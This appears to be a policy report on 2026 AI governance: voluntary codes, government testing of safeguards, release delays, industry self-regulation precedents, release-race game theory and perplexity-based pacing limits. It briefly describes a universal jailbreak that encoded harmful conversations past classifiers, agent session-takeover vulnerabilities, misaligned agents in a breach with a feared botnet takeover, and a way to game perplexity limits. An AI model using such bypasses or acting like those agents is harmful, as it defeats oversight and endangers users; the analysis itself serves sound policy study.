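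OpenAI has since widened its programme. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that approved organisations had mostly used the models themselves, but that from 22 June security vendors could build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into the products and services they sell. Many more defenders can benefit this way, but OpenAI has to rely on the vendors to know who their customers are.

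Google has combined both approaches. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies early access to advanced models so they can fix weaknesses before new threats arrive. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* also lists selected cloud customers and security partners among those given early access. When Argon became generally available, Google also offered the Cyber Permissive version for defensive work, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

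All three companies have signed the EU code, which could have helped to spread this approach. But OpenAI started its programme six months before the Commission could impose fines, and all three companies concentrated on cybersecurity, where their models had recently improved a great deal. If the code were the main cause, one might expect similar programmes for manipulation, another of the code's four compulsory risks. Cybersecurity also has the most customers who will pay for a less restricted model.

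Moonshot, which has not signed the EU code, tried to limit misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of the improvement it would otherwise have made.

Removing the material was a sensible choice for a company that publishes its weights. Users of an open model can delete a filter in minutes, but to teach the model what was left out, they would have to find the material and train the model on it. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 12 days after the launch. The model's remaining ability was very high, so the removal made the release somewhat more controlled but did not make the model safe from misuse.

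### Flaws that government testers found

The best evidence that government testing changes models comes from the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that both had tested several versions of its classifiers before it deployed them with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers developed a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to give a class of forbidden answers, by encoding harmful conversations so that the classifiers did not recognise them. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response rather than blocking only that technique.

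OpenAI gave a similar account that month. CAISI had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An outsider who combined them with another attack could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, but it had already launched the product, so users had been exposed.

In both cases the testers found a specific weakness and the company changed a specific safeguard, so the link between the testing and the change is much clearer than with a late release. The voluntary testing agreements deserve the credit, since no code required the companies to give these two bodies access. But the companies' own staff or other outsiders might soon have found the same flaws.

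Outside researchers found the flaw in Fable 5. According to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government imposed its export controls after learning of their report. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards.

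The fix probably did little to reduce the danger. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The new classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic has an interest in playing down a flaw in its own product, but CAISI agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

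Governments have no agreed way of deciding how serious such a flaw is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could discover it

The Amazon technique would score low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same things. A government using this scale might have asked for a better classifier and left the model online. Anthropic has also promised to give designated US agencies earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. Officials could find such a problem before launch.

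Government tests have less influence when the developer does not act on the results. In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations, according to The Decoder. The institutes published their assessment on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights four days later, as Forkast reports.

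K3 was much weaker than the leading American models, which may have made its release seem acceptable. It scored 32% on a test of exploit development, compared with an average of 76.2% for those models. Three months later, Moonshot removed the cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro. It may have been responding to the criticism of K3, or it may have noticed on its own that the new model would be far better at hacking.

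### Launches in the EU

European users have often received AI products late, but the best-known delays had little to do with the AI Act.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks | Privacy law |
| Google Bard, 2023 | Launched in July, months after the US and UK | Privacy law |
| Meta AI, 2024 | Postponed in June; arrived in March 2025 | Privacy law |
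| Llama 3.2 with vision, 2024 | Licence excluded developers based in the EU | Privacy law, according to Meta |
| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Reached iPhones in spring 2025 | Competition law, according to Apple |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Suspended in June, as elsewhere | US export controls |

Before the AI Act, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over OpenAI's use of personal data, and OpenAI restored it after making changes. Also before the Act, Google postponed Bard when Ireland's regulator said Google had not given it enough information about privacy. Meta paused its assistant in Europe after the Irish regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts.

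Meta's open models are a harder case. In July 2024 the company told Axios that it would withhold its next multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from the EU because European regulation was unpredictable. Axios reported that Meta's concern was training on Europeans' data under privacy law, not the AI Act. Meta kept the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025, four months before the AI Act's duties for such models began, so by then the Act may have contributed. People in the EU could still use products that companies elsewhere had built with these models, so the restriction mainly affected European developers.

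Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms, which requires some of Apple's products to work with those of its rivals. Apple was in a dispute with the European Commission over that law and had a reason to show customers the law's drawbacks. Even if Apple's explanation is true, the delay was unrelated to how dangerous its models were.

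US security policy delayed European access more clearly in 2026 than the AI Act did. Some American organisations could use Mythos 5 again in late June, long before ENISA got access. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks whether the unpublished US framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the AI Office could find it harder to examine an American model before its release, even if the developer were willing to share it.

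The AI Act could still delay European launches now that the Commission can impose fines. A company whose risk assessment is running late could release a model in the US first. But many developers release a model worldwide on the same day, so any delay the Act caused them would affect Americans too and would not show up as a gap between regions.

### Which changes can be traced to a code?

A change can be credited to a code if the code required or clearly encouraged it, the developer probably would not have made it otherwise, and no other cause explains it equally well. None of the main cases meets all three conditions.

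| Change | Did a code require it? | What else could explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days late | No, a government request did | Fear of export controls |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview | Arguably the Seoul pledge, but not in this form | Security, limited computing capacity, publicity |
| Separate public and vetted versions | No, but the EU code recognises staged access | Demand from security firms, fear of liability |
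| Stronger classifiers after government tests | No, access was voluntary | Other testers might have found the flaws |
| Moonshot removed cyberattack material | No | Criticism of its previous model |
| Late launches in the EU | No | Privacy law, competition law, US export controls |

Two of these changes have well-documented causes, and both resulted from dealing with governments rather than from signing a code. OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to, and Anthropic redesigned its classifiers because British and American government testers had defeated them.

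The EU code may have had effects that outsiders can't see. A developer might have added two weeks of testing or dropped a risky feature after reading its own risk assessment, and only the company and perhaps the AI Office would know. Before the Commission could impose fines, companies had less reason to change their plans.

To detect such effects, a researcher would have to compare signatories with similar developers that did not sign, before and after the code. The useful measure is the time from the end of a model's training to its release. Suppose that this fell from 60 to 50 days at signatories and from 60 to 40 days at the others. The estimated effect of the code would be

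(50 − 60) − (40 − 60) = 10 days.

In this example, the code slowed signatories by ten days even though they were releasing models faster than before. Anthropic's shorter intervals therefore do not rule out a delay caused by the code.

Comparing developers that signed the safety chapter with those that did not would be difficult. Only seven leading developers have signed, and the rest must still obey the AI Act. Companies also chose whether to sign, so the more cautious ones may have been more willing. A researcher could instead compare models from the same company just above and just below the chapter's threshold of 10^25 operations, but larger models usually take longer to test anyway.

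The AI Office could collect better evidence than any outsider. When training ends, it could ask each signatory for its planned launch date. It could then ask the company to state in its Model Report what it changed because of the risk assessment. Companies might exaggerate, but officials could compare their answers with internal test records.

California's law has made it harder to isolate the effect of the EU's code. A model released since the law took effect in January 2026 may have stronger safeguards because of that law rather than the code. The last five months of 2025 are easier to study because the AI Act's duties had begun and California's had not. But the European Commission could not yet issue fines, so finding no effect in those months would be weak evidence about the code's effect now that the Commission can.

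## What have voluntary codes achieved in other industries?

Voluntary codes have a mixed record in other industries. American chemical companies that joined their industry's code cut toxic emissions no faster than companies outside it, although they may have had fewer accidents. American nuclear operators have done much better under a scheme backed by a regulator and insurers. Social media platforms applied an EU code on disinformation unevenly, and Twitter left before the code gained legal weight. None of these codes was meant to delay a product, so they are better evidence on whether a code changes companies' conduct than on whether it slows releases.

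### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the chemical industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning.

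Companies set their own targets, much as signatories of the EU's AI code set their own risk tiers. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, so a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so for breaking the code.

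*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether self-regulation works without penalties. King and Lenox used the emissions reports that American factories must file by law, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility would normally emit given its size and sector, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

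Companies that joined the programme were dirtier than others in their sectors. In King and Lenox's simpler models, they also improved more slowly than non-members, but this gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Their results are therefore much stronger evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, however, the association's members improved no faster than before, while non-members improved more quickly.

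*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, criticised the earlier method because few companies had joined or left Responsible Care during the period, which made the more careful estimates imprecise, and because the data on factories' output were unreliable. The paper instead used pressures on a company's other plants, which helps separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. If regulators in New Jersey force a company to clean up a plant there, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but its plant in Louisiana doesn't automatically get cleaner.

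Their draft found no average reduction in pollution intensity. In the published version, members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants, while the average plant cut its pollution by 4% a year. The size of the harm depends on the method, but neither team found that membership reduced pollution on average.

The same two economists got the opposite result for accidents. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction, by one method, but only 0.66 by another. The benefit may also have been temporary. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no significant reduction in accidents among members between 1995 and 2010, possibly because other companies had caught up.

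A likely reason for the difference is that a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, whereas its neighbours suffer most of the harm from its emissions. A code that spreads good practice can help prevent explosions because companies already want to prevent them. Similarly, AI developers have good commercial reasons to stop a model from leaking customers' data, but weaker ones to spend an extra month checking whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

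### Did outside certification help?

Critics had long complained that nobody checked members' claims. In 1992 campaigners phoned 192 facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were able and willing to provide the information. From 2005 the association required certification by independent auditors.

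*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

King was more optimistic in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, where he credits the industry with responding to his criticism by adding outside checks and a way to discipline members. He also cites research suggesting that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But that research was published in 2005, the year certification became compulsory, so it could not have measured the effect of that requirement.

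The auditors certified management practices, so they could confirm that a company had a procedure for reducing waste even if the procedure achieved little. Outside inspection of an AI developer could have the same weakness if inspectors check that the company has a risk process but do not test the model.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for non-members, it is impossible to tell how much of that cut is due to Responsible Care.

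### What the chemical industry gained

Responsible Care did protect chemical companies' share prices from the effects of accidents at other companies. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, found that before Bhopal, an average chemical accident reduced the value of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. The loss rose to about 1.1% after Bhopal, then became negligible once Responsible Care was in place.

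The protection came from milder reactions to accidents at member companies, and non-members benefited just as much. Barnett and King think members' greater openness reassured people. That may be true, but the emissions studies suggest the programme may have calmed investors without making members much cleaner. An AI code could likewise reduce pressure for stricter laws before anyone knows whether it works.

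### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant damaged a reactor's fuel. Operators realised that one company's mistake could threaten all of them. Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the US has belonged to INPO continuously, and INPO now has 22 members.

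The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its methods in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Its teams visit each plant about every two years and compare it with standards that often go beyond federal rules. Between visits, INPO monitors performance data for early signs of decline. It has about 375 staff, including employees on loan from operators, and expected the industry to lend another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

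If an operator ignores a problem that inspectors find at its plant, such as neglected cooling pumps, INPO's chief executive can raise it with the operator's chief executive and then with its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the operator's membership. Poor results also affect a member's insurance premiums, and the industry's mutual insurer receives the inspection reports. If the problem breaks federal rules and the operator fails to report it, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out. King and Lenox note that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

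Leaving INPO would be expensive. Devanney, a blogger who writes about nuclear power, argues that a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also points out that operators in effect insure each other under the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, so a well-run company has a direct financial interest in how well its worst-run competitor maintains its plants.

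Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island, and more than 90% of the time in the three years before the article. INPO puts the median at over 93% in 2024, with industrial accident rates near their lowest ever. However, emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years.

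These figures don't show how much INPO contributed. Every operator is a member, so there is no comparison group. Operators also had a regulator and strong financial reasons to keep their plants running. Still, the record is impressive, and the scholar Joseph Rees, whom King and Lenox cite, concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

Observers disagree about why. Claims Journal credits the involvement of chief executives and harsh but private reviews by peers, rather than federal authority or penalties. Rees put more weight on the NRC, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The two explanations are compatible because a chief executive is more likely to take a private review seriously when an insurer reads it and a regulator could act on it.

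INPO also had an advantage that an AI code lacks. A reliable reactor is generally both safer and more profitable, because it spends less time shut down. INPO's members eventually produced more electricity, but an AI developer that delays a launch to run more tests may lose customers.

### The EU's code on disinformation

The EU Code of Practice on Disinformation is the closest legal precedent for the AI code. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed it in October 2018, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later. They promised to cut advertising income for people who spread disinformation, make political advertising more transparent, act against fake accounts and help researchers study the problem. The companies reported on their own progress, and the code carried no fines.

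The European Commission reviewed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in September 2020. It found that the code had made platforms more open about their policies, but that they applied it inconsistently across services and countries. It also criticised the lack of common definitions and of data that outsiders could use to check the companies' reports. A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 measures.

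Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, withdrew from the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023. Three months later, the main duties of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, began to apply to the company. Later that year the firm TrustLab, working for the code's signatories, compared six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain and found the highest rate of disinformation on Twitter. A single comparison can't show whether leaving the code affected that rate.

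On 1 July 2025 the code became part of the DSA's framework. It remains voluntary, but independent auditors now check the largest signatories' commitments every year, and the Commission can use the code as a benchmark when judging whether a platform complies with the law. Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

Some companies promised less as the legal consequences grew. In January 2025, Google's Kent Walker told the Commission that the company would drop all its fact-checking commitments before the code gained legal weight. Giving a voluntary code legal weight can therefore reduce the number of promises companies make, while making the remaining ones more reliable.

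Twitter, now X, was still subject to the law after it left the code. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025, partly for failings in its advertising archive and in researchers' access to data, two subjects that the code also covers. An AI developer might replace its flagship model several times during a two-year case.

### Which conditions hold for AI developers?

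| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO | Disinformation code | EU code for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | None at first; certification from 2005 | Visits about every two years | Annual audits since 2025 | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Penalties | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | Insurance costs, suspension, referral to the NRC | None at first; now fines under the DSA | Fines under the AI Act |
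| Shared exposure to one member's accident | Falling share prices | Shared liability and reputation | Weak | Partial |
| Credible threat of law | Possible new rules | A regulator that can close plants | The DSA, first as a proposal and then as law | The AI Act, already in force |

Unlike Responsible Care, the AI code has legal penalties behind it, since the Commission can fine developers and restrict their models. These powers would influence companies only if they expect the Commission to use them. The Commission also has much less capacity to inspect developers than INPO has to inspect its members. INPO has about 17 staff for each member, while the AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit would have between two and seven for each developer the drafters had in mind. Outside evaluators could make up part of the difference if they test models thoroughly rather than certify paperwork.

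AI developers are less exposed to one another's accidents. A disaster involving one company's model would probably bring stricter rules for everyone, but a smaller accident could send customers to a rival. Governments could increase the shared exposure by making developers split the cost of very large claims, as American nuclear operators do. A careful developer would then have a reason to demand better testing from a careless one. Setting fair contributions would be difficult, though, because nobody can yet measure the risk well.

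Competition also makes peer inspection harder. American nuclear operators could lend each other experts partly because regulation limited the competition between them. In an AI equivalent, Google's engineers might examine an unreleased model at OpenAI's offices. INPO forbids members to use what they learn for competitive advantage, but a similar rule would be hard for AI engineers to follow because they couldn't easily forget how a rival had trained its model.

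The oil industry faced a similar problem after the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010. A US presidential commission suggested that it copy INPO because the whole industry's reputation depends on "its lowest-performing members" (quoted in World Nuclear News, *Nuclear power a leader in safety*). The Oil & Gas Journal found the idea intriguing but warned that antitrust law, trade secrets and the variety of drilling methods could be obstacles. All three concerns apply to AI developers, whose methods also vary. Independent inspectors with no stake in a rival developer would avoid some of these difficulties, though they would know less about how the newest models work.

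The AI industry also lacks the public data that made Responsible Care's failure visible. King and Lenox could test the programme only because the law required factories to report their emissions, whether or not they were members. They warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries, and that a code can then act as a "smoke screen" behind which good and bad companies look alike. AI developers have no comparable duty to publish a standard measure of harm, and such a measure would reveal little about catastrophes that have not yet happened.

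Another difference is that it is too late to repair an AI model once its weights are public. By contrast, INPO's inspectors can return to a reactor and ask the operator to fix problems they missed, and a chemical company can install a better filter next year.

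## Can engagement with regulators make developers slow down?

Talks with regulators alone are unlikely to slow developers down, because a company that waits can lose customers to one that doesn't. Regulators could help by making early release expensive for every company, or by letting each company see that its rivals are waiting too. Several leading developers called for a slower pace in the autumn of 2026. By early December they were still debating how to measure it, and the US government preferred to let companies regulate themselves.

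### Why each developer releases

Suppose two developers have each finished a powerful model and must choose between releasing it now and spending three more months on safety work. If both wait, each gets 3 points. If both release, each gets 1, since they split the market and both risk a disaster. If only one releases, it takes customers from the other and gets 5, while the one that waited gets 0. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

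If its rival waits, a developer gets a payoff of 5 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If its rival releases, the developer gets 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. Releasing is the better choice either way, so both release and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when neither company is reckless.

A regulator can change the result by penalizing early release. The penalty's effect on the developer depends on its expected value, which is its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

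| A developer's choice | Its score if the rival waits | Its score if the rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 |
| Release, no penalty | 5 | 1 |
| Release, expected penalty of 1.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Release, expected penalty of 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

If the expected penalty is above 2, a developer does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. A penalty below 1 changes nothing. Between 1 and 2, each developer does best by doing the opposite of the other, so a penalty in this range tends to produce one early release instead of two. It may also encourage companies to announce launch dates early, since a rival that believes the announcement will wait.

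If a point in the game is worth €200 million, the EU's maximum fine of €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover equals 3 points. A company that sees a one-in-four chance of paying it expects to lose 0.75 points, so it will still release. Waiting is always the better choice only if that chance exceeds two in three. The AI Act also punishes developers for breaching their duties, not for releasing early. The Commission's power to take a model off the market could be a stronger deterrent than a fine, because the developer would lose the customers it hoped to win.

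Developers also meet the same rivals again every few months, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each company will wait as long as the other does, but will never wait again after a single early release. A company that breaks ranks gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 every time. If each round counts for a fraction *w* of the one before, waiting pays when

3 / (1 − w) ≥ 5 + w / (1 − w), which means w ≥ 1/2.

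Two careful companies could therefore slow down without penalty if each can see what the other is doing and cares enough about later rounds. Either condition could fail in AI. Much of the race happens inside the companies, where rivals can't easily see it, and a developer that thinks its next model could decide the race has little reason to care about later rounds.

### A third developer outside the code

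If we add a developer that has not signed the code and has no customers or assets in Europe, it will expect no penalty. As before, a company that releases alone gets 5, companies that release together get 1 each, and a company that waits while any other releases gets 0. The added developer will release because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the others all wait, and 1 instead of 0 if any of them release.

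With an expected penalty of 2.5, the two developers inside the code still wait, because releasing would leave each of them with −1.5. Waiting gives them 0 each, whereas without the code all three developers would have released and got 1 each. When the two were the only developers, the same penalty raised their payoffs from 1 to 3. The public is also still exposed to an early release by the third developer. Both companies inside the code have a reason to leave it if it is voluntary, to lobby against the penalty if it is not, or to launch outside Europe.

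The result depends heavily on how good the outsider's model is. If that model is far enough behind, the companies that wait keep most of their customers and score 2.5 instead of 0, which leaves them better off than they would be without the code. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored less than half the average of the leading American models on a test of exploit development, so by that measure the American companies had some time to wait.

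American developers can slow down only while they have a lead over China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk from superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would have American developers resume, but as slowly as they could without losing to China.

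### The call to pace the frontier

The public debate began on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei posted the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The essay gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is that the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

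Amodei wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

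His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

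The first step, evaluators, would let rivals see whether a company is keeping its word. The second, an agreement, would let companies wait together, and the third, international talks, would bring in the developer outside the code. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and would be free to publish what they find.

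Constantin also points out that the essay does not mention Europe, where much of what it describes has been binding since August 2025. This criticism is fair on testing and incident reports. But Article 55 of the AI Act does not require evaluators to work inside a company, and it sets no limit on how fast a developer may improve its models.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei within hours. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Musk posted, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counts four leading labs that endorsed a slower pace in nine hours. Many of their employees had already done so in July, when more than a thousand people at AI labs asked for a pacing mechanism.

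These statements committed nobody to a date or a limit. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 eight weeks after the essay and 69 days after the previous version, about the same interval as before. A company can sincerely support a joint slowdown and still continue until the others agree, as the game predicts, so its support is poor evidence that a slowdown will happen. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) already described a split over the idea four days later.

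### Does competition already reward safety?

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with Amodei. At the White House later in September, he talked about companies developing "robust internal controls" for their own systems, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The argument for leaving safety to competition is that customers avoid products they can't trust. A bank will not give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent might break into another company. In the game, this would reduce the payoff from releasing alone. If that payoff were 2.5 instead of 5, each company would wait if it expected its rival to wait, and release only if it expected its rival to release. Regulators would then only need to reassure each company that the other would wait, and wouldn't need a penalty.

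Amodei accepts part of this argument. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread because they attract staff and customers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also thinks there is real commercial pressure in the other direction.

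Competition probably rewards safety most when an unsafe model harms the people who pay for it, just as chemical companies had more reason to prevent explosions than pollution. Customers have little reason to leave a developer whose model breaks into a company they have never heard of. Investors may reward speed. In late September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and few investors would invest at that valuation if they expected the company to fall behind.

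### Washington's answer

The Trump administration opposed a new regulator before Amodei wrote his September essay. David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Fortune (2026) reported in August that he had argued that models would face long queues for approval and that the rules would handicap the US against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints".

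Sacks is right that a developer outside the rules could undo much of their effect. But his argument assumes that China will never accept any constraint, and the two governments have since taken a small step towards cooperation. Amodei's second essay welcomes White House efforts to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments could use the hotline to discuss a slowdown, though they are still far from one.

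Queues are a more practical objection. If testing took 30 days and a regulator could test only two models at once, the third developer in line would wait up to 60 days, and the delay would depend on the regulator's staffing instead of the model's danger. A law could avoid this by letting a developer launch if the regulator missed its deadline, but an understaffed regulator would then let models launch before it had finished testing them.

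President Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September instead of creating a regulator. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page text, which Trump called "morally binding". The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. The companies also agreed to prevent their systems from hacking other systems in unintended ways. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

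Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". If the companies do admit evaluators, the accord could help them trust each other, but it gives them little reason to wait because a company that breaks its word faces no penalty. The administration has also intervened more than the vice president's remarks suggest. Three months before the accord, it pressed OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

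### Can developers agree on a limit?

In a more specific proposal, posted on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as confidence in the safeguards grew. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

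A limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each word or part of a word, the model gives a probability to the piece that actually comes next. If *n* pieces get the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

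perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

Under a common limit, no developer could go below a set perplexity until researchers can understand and monitor AI well enough. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text, so a lower number is better. If a model gives three successive pieces of text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely pieces. Developers usually track the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

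Perplexity could show a regulator how strong a model is months before its release, or even if the developer never releases it. Developers can measure it after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from text. Perplexity may also be a better guide than computing power, which the AI Act uses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator at METR who points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

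Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warns that loss has drawbacks as a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and write code.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss after pretraining, but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on perplexity would have treated the two models the same. It could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, or give them time to find better ways to train.

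Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If this also held for the leading closed models, six months under a limit would still bring about 3.1 months of normal progress, a delay of 2.9 months (1.5 to 3.9 across the likely range). This probably overstates the delay, because developers would put more effort into the methods still open to them.

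Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose that one piece of text in a hundred contains a Z, and that a developer removes all of them from its training data. If the model now gives such a piece a one-in-a-million chance instead of one in four, its loss rises by

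0.01 × ln(250,000) ≈ 0.12,

and its perplexity rises from 4 to about 4.5. A limit of 4.2 would stop the original model but allow the altered one, which could be almost as capable. Few companies would try anything so crude, but there are many subtler ways to make a model worse at predicting text without making it much less useful.

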